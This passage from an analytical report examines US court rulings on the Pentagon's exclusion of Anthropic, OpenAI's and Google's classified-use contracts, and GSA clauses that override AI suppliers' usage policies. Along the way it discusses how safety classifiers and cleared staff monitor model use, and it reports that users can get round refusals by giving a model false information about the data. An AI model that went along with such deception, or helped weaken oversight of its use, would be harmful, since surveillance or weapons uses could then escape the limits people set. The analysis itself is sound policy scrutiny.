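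On that reading, the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude were enough, because Anthropic controls how the model works and can therefore deny the Pentagon a function it wants, whether out of malice or conscience.

Judge Henderson thought this defeated the law's purpose. She relied on its text and legislative history to read it as a defence against "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. If openly enforcing a contract counts as manipulation, she argued, then any contractor willing to enforce a limit that the Pentagon considers unreasonable becomes a certain risk rather than a possible one. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, makes the same complaint on behalf of suppliers generally.

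The dissent's argument seems stronger. Words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" naturally narrow the meaning of the general phrase that follows them, and nearly all commercial software comes with some limit on its use. The majority can answer that a limit isn't enough by itself, because the secretary must also find a danger to national security. But the judges deferred to him so much on that question that the requirement may offer suppliers little protection. The majority's reading could even apply to a cloud company that enforces strict rules of its own, such as AWS's limits on face recognition, if the Pentagon came to depend on the product.

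The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company favoured more AI regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. The majority left the weighing of risks on each side to the president and the secretary of war.

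### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different designations under different laws, so the government can obey both decisions. The California judgment removed the broadest measures, and the Washington decision left in place the one that covers the Pentagon's own systems.

| Measure | Whom it affected | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's order of 27 February | All federal agencies | Judge Lin barred agencies from carrying it out |
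| Hegseth's contractor ban of 27 February | Every company that does business with the US military | Unlawful; the government concedes that no statute supported it |
| Section 3252 designation | Anthropic as a supplier or subcontractor for the Pentagon's national security systems | Judge Lin set it aside |
| Section 4713 designation | Claude in the Pentagon's systems, whether the Pentagon or its contractors put it there | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

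The different statutes only partly explain why the courts disagreed. Both considered why the same officials had acted in the same week, but the California court found retaliation for speech, while the appeals court found a disagreement over a contract. Part of the difference may come from what each court was judging. The California case centred on the president's insults and the contractor ban, whereas the appeals court was reviewing a formal decision about the Pentagon's own supply chain, which is easier to see as ordinary purchasing.

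On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice Congress required. The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the other case, the government appealed against Judge Lin's March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

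For now, the law is close to what the cloud companies described in March. They can sell Claude to businesses and civilian agencies, and the Pentagon can bar it from its own systems and from contractors' work on those systems. AWS has continued to add Claude models to GovCloud.

Contractors have had less certainty than the cloud companies. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, wrote in July that companies were being asked to certify their position on Anthropic, although the legal basis for many of these requests was unsettled. It warned that the section 4713 designation might still require some contractors to monitor and report their use of Claude. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (Law360, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). The law doesn't require them to stop,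 but a company with many contracts may find it cheaper to cancel its Claude account than to prove which contracts didn't involve Claude. The Pentagon could then get part of what Hegseth sought through his ban without having to defend the ban.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems

The chief information officer's memorandum gave the Pentagon 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks, and from the lists and markets its staff use to buy technology. The California judgment dates the memorandum 5 March, while Bot Mutiny, following the appeals court's opinion, gives 6 March. Either way, the deadline fell at the start of September.

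The March injunction complicated the legal basis for the removal but did not necessarily prevent it. Judge Lin treated the memorandum as part of the section 3252 designation, which she had suspended. The Pentagon could still rely on section 4713 or use another supplier.

In October, news reports conflicted over whether Claude was still in use in Maven, a Palantir system that the military uses to analyse intelligence and identify targets. Outsiders can't easily check because the system is classified, and neither can Anthropic, which has no access to the copies it supplied. To replace Claude, Palantir would have to connect another model, adjust its instructions, and test whether analysts get equally good answers.

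## OpenAI's models at the Pentagon: from Azure to a direct contract

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Pentagon could still get OpenAI's models during the last months of that ban because Microsoft sold them on Azure under its own terms. OpenAI now has a direct contract with the Pentagon and says it can enforce its limits on classified networks by running its own safety systems there.

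### Testing through Microsoft during the ban

In June 2023 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was opening GPT-4 and GPT-3 to customers of Azure Government, its cloud for US government agencies. An official at the Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon office that gathers and shares military research, confirmed that it would experiment with the models. Microsoft hosted the models in its commercial cloud, and the text that agencies sent stayed within Microsoft's service.

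In March 2026 WIRED, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Pentagon had experimented with the Azure service in 2023. According to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, a Microsoft spokesperson told WIRED that the service had become available to the US government that year, subject to Microsoft's terms, but didn't say when the Pentagon got access. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI immediately answered Gizmodo's questions. The research centre's 2023 statement makes WIRED's report easy to believe, though nothing in either account suggests that anyone used the models in combat.

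Microsoft also proposed uses much closer to combat. In a presentation at a Space Force training seminar in October 2023, one of its employees suggested using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to train battle management systems, the software commanders use to follow and direct a fight. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) published both companies' replies. Microsoft said the work had not begun, and that any Pentagon use of OpenAI's tools through a Microsoft contract would fall under Microsoft's policies. OpenAI said it had no part in the pitch, no partnerships with defence agencies, and "no evidence" that anyone had used its models this way.

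These replies are compatible because a usage policy binds only those who agree to it. A Pentagon researcher who used ChatGPT on OpenAI's website accepted OpenAI's ban, but if she used the same model through Azure, she did so under Microsoft's contract. OpenAI could have required Microsoft to pass on the ban, but Microsoft's reply suggests that OpenAI hadn't. OpenAI's lack of evidence also means little, since Microsoft ran the models and held the prompts.

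OpenAI had earlier declined to say whether it would enforce its ban on military use against the Pentagon, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). In January 2024, OpenAI replaced the ban with a policy that still prohibited developing or using weapons and injuring people, but no longer excluded military customers as such. OpenAI said it wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

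### Classified Azure before a classified contract

In May 2024 DefenseScoop reported that Microsoft had installed GPT-4 for the Pentagon in a top secret Azure cloud with no connection to outside networks. That August, Microsoft and Palantir began offering AI services to defence and intelligence agencies in classified environments, in a partnership centred on GPT-4 (Fortune, 2024).

Those dates seem to conflict with Axios's description of Claude, which arrived in November 2024, as the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. The timing of Azure's approval may explain the difference, since Microsoft's spokesperson told WIRED that the Azure service wasn't approved for top secret work until 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced level 6 approval that April, which completed its authorisation for every level of US government classification.

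OpenAI later said it had held off on signing its own classified contract because it didn't feel its safeguards were ready. Microsoft was authorised to run OpenAI's models on secret networks ten months before OpenAI signed such a contract. OpenAI's statement about the new contract doesn't mention access through Azure, so an analyst who uses GPT that way may be bound only by whatever terms Microsoft has agreed with the Pentagon.

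### What OpenAI agreed to in February 2026

OpenAI had already signed a direct agreement with the Pentagon in 2025, worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes. In early February 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil for unclassified work. Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that the company had spent months considering whether its employees would accept this, because the Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses" allowed. The service seems to have arrived only on 31 August, after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

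OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on classified networks on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. OpenAI published the clauses on permitted use but only described the terms governing how it would deploy and supervise the model.

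Under the published clauses, the Pentagon may use the model "for all lawful purposes". The model may not direct autonomous weapons on its own if "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause adds no limit where no such rule exists. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a group that campaigns on AI contracts, concluded that the weapons language does not constrain the Pentagon. The original surveillance clause had a similar weakness, because it prohibited only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information and tied that ban to existing legal authorities.

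OpenAI strengthened the surveillance terms on 2 March. The new wording prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, explicitly including "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" with personal data bought from companies. But if the analyst asked GPT to summarise a foreign suspect's messages and half the people in them turned out to be American, the agency could say it hadn't deliberately monitored them.

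The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. This exclusion may restrict surveillance more than the wording about intent does, because checking which agency holds an account is much easier than checking what an analyst meant to do.

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies on surveillance and weapons "as they exist today", so later changes wouldn't loosen its limits. That would matter a lot for weapons, because the defence secretary can rewrite Pentagon policy without Congress. But the published clauses don't clearly have this effect. They give a date for the Pentagon directive on testing autonomous systems, but the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. An unpublished clause may settle the matter. Even if the contract does freeze the rules, that would only give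 OpenAI an argument in a contract dispute. It wouldn't let the company see or block a request.

### Cloud-only deployment and the safety stack

Cloud-only deployment means that the model runs in data centres and not on "edge" devices, such as a computer inside a drone. OpenAI argues that this term rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on board. It does rule out a drone that carries its own copy of GPT and keeps attacking after it loses contact. But a model in a data centre can still send instructions to a weapon while the two are connected, and can rank targets for people or other software. OpenAI couldn't tell from cloud deployment alone what a target list was for.

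OpenAI uses the term "safety stack" for the protections it places on and around the model, including classifiers. It says that it keeps "full discretion" over them, that it won't supply a model with its guardrails off, and that running and updating the classifiers will let it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. If the stack works as described, OpenAI could see warnings and perhaps block requests, neither of which Anthropic could do with Claude Gov.

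On a sealed network, though, OpenAI can't do any of this from its own offices. People with clearance have to read the warnings and install each new classifier inside the network, probably after the Pentagon and the cloud operator have tested it. OpenAI's discretion over its safety stack therefore depends on how much access the Pentagon and the operator give OpenAI's staff.

OpenAI says cleared engineers will work alongside government users and cleared safety researchers will stay "in the loop". The engineers' role is clearer. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on contract papers that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. It reports that the engineers' job is to help government employees install and use the system, and that they "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including combatant commands.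 The contract amendment that describes this job also has a section on "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it.

An engineer at a command might notice a forbidden use, but their job would be to help the customer, and they couldn't freely describe secret operations to colleagues without clearance. People using classified systems also see only what their own work requires. A safety researcher with records of many requests would be far better placed to notice a surveillance programme, but OpenAI hasn't said whether its researchers get such records or can stop a use themselves.

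OpenAI's last resort is to end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. To do so, it would have to learn of the breach and risk the kind of treatment Anthropic received. The clauses OpenAI has published also don't settle what happens when its classifiers block something lawful. The Pentagon could point to "all lawful purposes" and OpenAI to its "full discretion". If OpenAI's account is right, the Pentagon accepted more continuing technical control from OpenAI than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov, although fear of such control was one of the Pentagon's reasons for excluding Anthropic.

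### "Safety theater"

OpenAI presented its agreement as stronger than Anthropic's. It said other labs had reduced their models' guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI said it would instead combine contract terms with safeguards it ran itself.

Amodei attacked this claim in a 1,600-word memo to Anthropic's staff, which soon leaked. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, he wrote that in military applications such safeguards were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He argued that a model has no way to determine whether a human will review its answer before someone acts on it, whether the records it is analysing belong to Americans, or whether their owners consented. He added that users can get round refusals, often simply by giving the model false information about the data. Palantir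 had offered both labs a classifier meant to block certain uses, but Amodei thought its real purpose was to placate unhappy employees.

Amodei was writing about a competitor on the day the Pentagon announced that it would exclude his company. Goldman (2026) reported in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* that Amodei also called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and many of Altman's comments "straight up lies". Amodei later apologised for the memo's tone and said the memo was out of date. His technical argument doesn't depend on the percentages, which are rhetoric.

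OpenAI is right that a written ban does little when the lab can't observe the use. The Intercept noted that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. Anthropic had negotiated hard over its two prohibitions but couldn't check whether the military followed them on a classified network. A classifier that OpenAI controlled, with staff able to read its warnings, would be an improvement.

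Amodei's criticism applies best to uses that depend on context. A classifier could probably recognise a request for help with a nerve agent, but if an analyst asks for a map of the contacts in a file labelled "foreign intercepts", it can judge only by the label. Detecting bulk surveillance would require someone to look across many requests and know where the data came from, so the researchers' access matters more than the quality of the filter. The same problem would make Anthropic's preferred contract wording ineffective if the Pentagon chose to ignore it. A written ban works better with customers that mean to comply, such as the law enforcement contractors who asked Anthropic for permission first.

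Amodei wrote that near the end of the talks the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if Anthropic deleted wording on "analysis of bulk acquired data", the use that worried it most. OpenAI's amendment of 2 March partly addresses that use, but only where the monitoring is deliberate. OpenAI had already claimed that its protections were better when, two days after the amendment, its national security policy lead, Connie LaRossa, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated", with three months set aside to settle technical details.

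### A model that rarely refuses

A safety stack also depends on how often the underlying model refuses. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes an updated contract document that would have required OpenAI to deliver "Mission Models" built for national security, with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government had both signed a separate document, dated 6 February, for an update with the same number.

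OpenAI said the document was an earlier Pentagon draft and that the company had rejected the phrase. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew that within hours, and days later said it wasn't the final text. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The Intercept had asked only for signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. It is suing OpenAI over copyright in a separate case.

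The document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a model, but not that OpenAI agreed to supply one. The contract of 27 February keeps the heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the text under it is blacked out. It would be unsurprising if OpenAI had reduced refusals somewhat, since Anthropic made the same kind of change for Claude Gov. This would also be consistent with OpenAI's promise not to supply a model without safety training, because a model can keep that training and still refuse much less often.

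### Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the others

Google reached its own classified agreement in late April 2026. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, citing The Information, reports that the parties agree the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons, without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. In Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Google DeepMind scientist Alex Turner criticises his employer for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

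Google makes the model and owns a cloud, so it could keep more control than a lab that depends on someone else's data centres, but it appears to have given up that control in the contract. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, Google mentioned logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance as areas of its government work, but the reported contract allows "any lawful government purpose".

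On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the purpose as "lawful operational use" on networks at levels 6 and 7, with level 7 handling more highly classified work. OpenAI told the Associated Press that its part was the agreement it had already announced (*Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*, 2026).

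Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes models, accepted the loosest known terms. A person familiar with its agreement told Bloomberg that Nvidia would impose no usage policy or model licence stricter than US law, even for developing autonomous weapons. ThePrint's *Tech firms including Microsoft & Amazon hand Pentagon more control* (2026), which carried the story, also quotes a general statement of support from AWS. Microsoft declined to comment.

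| Supplier | Use allowed | Known limits on surveillance and weapons | Who controls the safety filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Clauses tied to existing rules; no deliberate domestic surveillance | OpenAI, by its own account |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not be used" wording, with no veto | Google, which must adjust them on request |
| Nvidia | Anything US law allows | None beyond the law | Not public |
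| Microsoft, AWS, Oracle, SpaceX, Reflection | Lawful operational use | Not public | Not public |

One of the companies has wording that calls for human oversight when AI systems act autonomously or semi-autonomously on missions, but the Associated Press's source didn't name the company. The Intercept found no oversight section in the papers it obtained on Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but this is weak evidence because it was still waiting for their contracts on classified deployment.

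Microsoft and AWS also host models from other labs, so their terms matter for more than their own models. If AWS has promised the Pentagon any lawful use of a service that includes a lab's model, and the lab's terms prohibit some lawful uses, AWS has to resolve the conflict. Its agreement with the Pentagon may do so, or may exclude other companies' models.

In July the Office of Senator Warren (2026) asked the companies other than OpenAI for copies of their agreements. The senator also asked how much of the requests and answers on compartmented networks their cleared staff could see, and whether a company could stop a use that crossed one of its red lines. She pointed out that neither the Pentagon nor the companies had published the full contracts.

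### OpenAI through Amazon

When OpenAI signed its Defense Department deal in February, it wasn't yet on Amazon's cloud, which the government uses, as Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, OpenAI had already revised its agreement with Microsoft after becoming a for-profit company the previous autumn, and the new version let it sell to national security customers through rival clouds. In March, OpenAI agreed with AWS to sell to the US government for both classified and unclassified work, as Gülen (2026) reported in *OpenAI and AWS partner to sell AI to US government*, citing The Information.

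The unclassified part is now in place, since agencies can use OpenAI's GPT models through Bedrock in GovCloud. Progress on classified networks is less clear. At the start of May, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's tools weren't yet deployed there but that the work was under way, presumably referring to the new contract and not to what Microsoft had already installed.

Selling through AWS could also make it harder for OpenAI to provide the supervision it promised. AWS advertises "zero operator access" for the software that runs these models in GovCloud, a design intended to keep even the service's operators from accessing customers' data. If AWS uses the same design on classified networks, OpenAI's cleared researchers would need a special arrangement to see any requests.

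## US purchasing rules that override a supplier's terms

The Pentagon negotiated its AI agreements with each company separately, but civilian agencies often buy software on terms that the General Services Administration (GSA) has already settled with a reseller. Those terms determine whether a lab's usage policy binds an agency and what the lab can do if the agency breaks it. In 2026 GSA also wrote a clause specifically for AI. The first draft would have overridden usage policies almost entirely.

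### Buying through a schedule contract

A schedule contract is a standing agreement between GSA and a seller that lists products, prices and terms. Agencies can order from the list without negotiating a new contract. The seller doesn't have to be the company that made the product. Carahsoft, for example, sells other companies' software under its schedule contract.

Suppose the analyst's agency orders an intelligence-analysis program from Carahsoft, and the program's maker uses Claude through Bedrock. The agency has a contract with Carahsoft, Carahsoft has one with the program's maker, and the maker has agreements with AWS and Anthropic. The agency has promised Anthropic nothing unless someone wrote Anthropic's terms into the order or the schedule contract.

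GSA's rules allow a supplier's usage policy to become part of a government contract. They define a "commercial supplier agreement" as the standard terms a company offers the public, including terms of service shown on screen at sign-up. A usage policy that forms part of such terms, as Anthropic's does on Bedrock, would seem to qualify. Schedule contracts typically include these agreements, as the law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). But including them may do little to help the supplier, as the software company Avue found.

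### Avue's attempt to enforce its licence

Avue Technologies makes software that automates administrative work, and it sold subscriptions to federal agencies through Carahsoft. In 2012 GSA and Carahsoft amended Carahsoft's schedule contract to add Avue's service and a version of Avue's licence that GSA had approved. The attached copy of the licence was an unsigned template with a placeholder for the client's name.

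The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered a one-year subscription in September 2015, with options for four more years. A year later Avue learned from an anonymous text message that the agency didn't intend to renew. According to *Avue Technologies Corporation v. HHS* (Stark, 2024), an opinion of the federal appeals court that hears government contract disputes, Avue then checked what the FDA's account holders had been doing. It accused the agency of breaking Avue's licence terms and violating its intellectual property rights. The FDA let the subscription lapse and denied the accusations. Its contracting officer, the official responsible for the purchase, pointed out that the FDA's contract was with Carahsoft and said Avue could ask Carahsoft to bring the claim on its behalf.

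Carahsoft did not sponsor the claim, so in 2019 Avue went alone to the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, a tribunal for disputes between agencies and their contractors. Under the Contract Disputes Act, only a "contractor", meaning a party to a government contract, can bring a case there. The board dismissed the case in 2022, reasoning that Avue's licence wasn't a procurement contract because the government hadn't acquired anything directly from Avue.

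In March 2024 the appeals court overturned the dismissal on a fairly narrow ground. To get a hearing, Avue only had to make a non-frivolous allegation that it was party to a procurement contract. It had done so, because its licence was part of Carahsoft's schedule contract and the FDA's order, both of which the government conceded were procurement contracts. The court left the board to decide whether Avue had enforceable rights.

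Fenwick's *The Power of Procurement Contracts* (2024) called the ruling a "glimmer of hope" for software makers and advised them to get their licences incorporated into the contract between the reseller and the government. The National Law Review's *Finally Invited to the Party?* (2024) was more cautious and told companies to read further before filing a claim.

The caution was justified. Avue had already done what Fenwick recommended, but it still lost when the case returned to the board. According to Whitcomb Law's *Avue v. HHS*, the board was willing to assume that the licence bound the government, but it decided that no federal procurement contract gave Avue rights it could enforce. The FDA had paid Carahsoft, and neither the schedule contract nor the order named Avue as a party.

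A lab that sells through a reseller and a cloud company would be in a weaker position than Avue. Avue ran its own service, so it could examine the FDA's account activity before complaining. Anthropic can't see what an agency does with Claude on Bedrock. It would need someone else to discover a breach and a reseller willing to bring the claim. A reseller that depends on agencies for its business has little reason to accuse one of them of breaking a single supplier's terms.

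### The duty to keep supplying during a dispute

A supplier that can't sue might try to cut the customer off instead. GSA's standard terms for commercial purchases have long restricted this. Paragraph 552.212-4(w) changes parts of any supplier agreement attached to a government contract, so a supplier that believes an agency has broken the agreement must pursue a legal claim and keep performing in the meantime.

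GSA kept the term when it replaced its purchasing rules in stages, after an April 2025 executive order required agencies to cut nonessential regulations. The new text accompanies *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), a memorandum from GSA's senior procurement executive. The paragraph dates from July 2026 and is now numbered (v). Under it, a supplier may not "unilaterally revoke, terminate or suspend any rights granted to the Government", except as the contract allows. A supplier that believes the agency is in breach must use the Contract Disputes Act or another federal statute "while continuing performance". GSA has a nearly identical term for noncommercial purchases.

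GSA's terms direct a lab that sells through a reseller to the Contract Disputes Act, but after *Avue*, the board may decide that the lab isn't a party entitled to use the act. Another federal statute might help if an agency had copied a supplier's software, but an agency that breaks a usage policy normally hasn't copied anything.

The rule also affects cloud companies. AWS reserves the right to suspend a Bedrock customer who ignores an email about suspected abuse. It probably can't use that right against an agency buying under GSA's terms unless the government contract repeats it. Read strictly, the rule could even stop AWS from suspending an account that a thief had taken over, although the agency would gladly agree to the suspension.

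GSA's terms restrict closing an agency's account, the lab's most powerful response, more clearly than they restrict refusing individual requests. The rule protects rights the government has been granted, so if the agency's licence never covered domestic surveillance, a filter that blocks a surveillance request arguably takes away no right. A refusal trained into the model is even less likely to break the rule, because the model already had that behaviour when it was supplied.

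Other parts of the same paragraph limit a usage policy in less obvious ways:

- **Changes after the sale.** A supplier can't impose a material change to its terms without the government's agreement, and any change to the government's rights or obligations is material. If Anthropic added a new prohibition to its policy next spring, it would not bind an agency that had already signed.
- **Audits.** A supplier whose agreement allows audits may check the agency's compliance at its own expense. If it finds a discrepancy, it may send a bill, which the agency can dispute.
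- **Compensation.** A promise by the government to cover a supplier's losses is generally unenforceable, since Congress hasn't approved the money. Anthropic's requirement that Bedrock customers defend it against claims would probably fail against an agency.

These rules make sense for ordinary software. If an agency installs a payroll program on 600 computers after paying for 500, the supplier can recover the money later, and nobody should miss a salary because of the dispute. An agency also can't reasonably run a public service on a product that the supplier may switch off whenever it thinks the agency has broken a term. The reasoning is weaker for a usage policy. If an agency uses a model to track protesters, paying the lab two years later doesn't undo the tracking, and the lab would have to keep supplying the model throughout the case.

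### March 2026: "any lawful Government purpose"

On 6 March 2026, two days after Anthropic was notified that it was excluded from Pentagon systems, GSA published a draft AI clause, 552.239-7001, which it planned to add to schedule contracts in a routine update. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) pointed out that this avoided the usual rulemaking process and left very little time for comments. GSA later extended the comment deadline to 3 April.

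GSA's draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence, lasting the length of the contract, to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) noted that this closely resembled the term Anthropic had refused to accept from the Pentagon. The draft also prohibited an AI system from turning down a request for output or analysis because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or a service provider.

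GSA added that the ban didn't require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, so a refusal that Anthropic had trained into Claude could stay. But a separate filter that blocked the analyst's request because Anthropic's policy prohibited it would probably have had to be switched off, since that doesn't require changing the weights. The draft would have let the lab keep trained refusals, its least precise control, but not the filter, which it could adjust for a particular customer.

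When parts of a GSA contract conflict, the schedule of supplies and services takes precedence, and supplier agreements rank third. The draft also treated the AI clause as part of the first group and gave it precedence over the policies and commercial terms of both the contractor and any "service provider". That term covered any company that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI system without being party to the government's contract. It would have included both Anthropic and AWS in the analyst's case.

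The reseller would have been responsible for both companies' compliance. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a seller that has a click-through agreement with its AI provider and can't negotiate the terms. The seller would have promised the government unrestricted lawful use of a model that its own agreement restricted. If Anthropic had enforced its policy, the seller would have breached its contract with the government.

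The draft would also have made human monitoring harder. It required "eyes off" handling, which let people read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. They also had to record each access in a log the government could see. AWS requires customers of Claude Fable to accept human review of flagged traffic, and readers of the contract could have disagreed about whether that review was strictly necessary.

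The only way around these rules was for the agency and the contractor to agree to change certain paragraphs for a particular order, including the one containing the licence and the ban on refusals. A lab with a product that an agency badly wanted might have restored its policy that way, but it would have had to persuade the agency for each order, usually through a reseller.

### June 2026: a narrower licence

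GSA published a revised draft in June, after the first round of comments. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that GSA had removed both the licence for any lawful purpose and the ban on policy-based refusals. The new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work defined in the contract or order. It also covered only the commercially available features needed for that work, so an agency couldn't use it to demand a special version of a model with fewer refusals.

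This was a large concession to suppliers. If the agency ordered a program for summarising correspondence, the contractor no longer had to promise that the program would do anything else the law allowed. The lab's policy could apply to the ordered work, and the contract's scope limited any other use. An agency could still define the scope broadly, and an order for "intelligence analysis" might leave a lot of room for dispute.

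GSA made other concessions. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it capped contractors' liability for the cost of removing a system and agreed to give them written notice and a chance to fix problems before terminating a contract for cause. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that GSA had replaced its ban on foreign AI with conditions on ownership and control, which left some room for open-source parts developed abroad.

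The June draft still passed duties down to companies according to their role, such as developing, operating or integrating a model. These duties were a problem for open-weight models, because a developer that has published its weights may not know of the contractor using them, let alone have a contract with it. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but called these duties unworkable for open-weight developers (PSC, 2026).

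### The final clause

GSA issued the final text at the end of September through a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its published regulations before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October, though contracting officers could use it earlier or add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to schedule contracts in an update on 6 November. Formal rulemaking, with public comments, is still to come, so the text could change again.

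The clause applies when the government buys a large language model, a chatbot, an AI agent or a product in which such a model is a material feature. It generally doesn't apply when a contractor uses AI only on its internal systems. Under the final text, an engineer at the reseller can ask Claude to draft an invoice without bringing the reseller's contract under the clause.

| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
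|---|---|---|---|
| Use the government may make of the system | Any lawful government purpose | Purposes and scope in the contract or order | No return to the March licence reported |
| Refusals based on a supplier's policy | Forbidden, but no retraining required | Ban removed | No return of the ban reported |
| Companies below the main contractor | Contractor answers for every service provider | Duties depend on a company's role | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
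| Government's right to suspend use | Until performance problems are fixed | Until performance problems are fixed | At any time |

When GSA's AI contract clause applies, it prevails over any conflicting policy, terms of service or click-through agreement, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A reseller can't avoid the clause by citing an agreement that an agency employee clicked on during installation. The clause displaces only the supplier's terms that conflict with it.

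The contractor must pass the clause down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an AI model used on government data. GSA also defined a subcontractor as a firm that processes, transmits or handles that data. A cloud company that runs the model clearly fits this definition, but a lab that only supplied the weights may not. On Bedrock, where AWS doesn't share prompts with Anthropic, AWS would have to accept the clause, but Anthropic might not have to. On Microsoft Foundry, where Anthropic runs Claude and processes the data, the clause would cover Anthropic.

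This outcome is close to what Nvidia had asked for. Its chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The outcome spares a developer from duties it can't carry out, but it also means that the company with the strongest interest in the usage policy may not be a party to any of the contracts through which the government sets its terms.

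**Notice of changes.** The contractor has seven days to tell the government about a material change that makes the model more biased, weakens its safety guardrails or degrades its performance. GSA's March draft set the same deadline. The duty mainly concerns weakened guardrails, so if a lab made its model refuse more requests, the contractor would have to report it only if the extra refusals counted as worse performance. An agency would count them that way if the refusals kept its analysts from doing their work.

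**Suspension.** GSA has broadened the government's right to suspend its use of the model. The government may now do so "at any time", whereas in June it could do so only until the supplier had dealt with performance problems. The supplier cannot suspend its service in the same way, because GSA's older term still requires it to keep performing. An agency can therefore stop using Claude overnight, as several did in February 2026, but Anthropic would have to bring a claim and wait for the outcome.

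### Whether a usage policy survives

A lab's usage policy still applies wherever it doesn't conflict with GSA's final clause, provided that the policy was part of the government's contract. Most prohibitions in a usage policy probably don't conflict with the clause. A ban on domestic surveillance, for example, limits what an agency may do with a model, whereas the clause is mainly about protecting data, checking the model's quality and supervising subcontractors.

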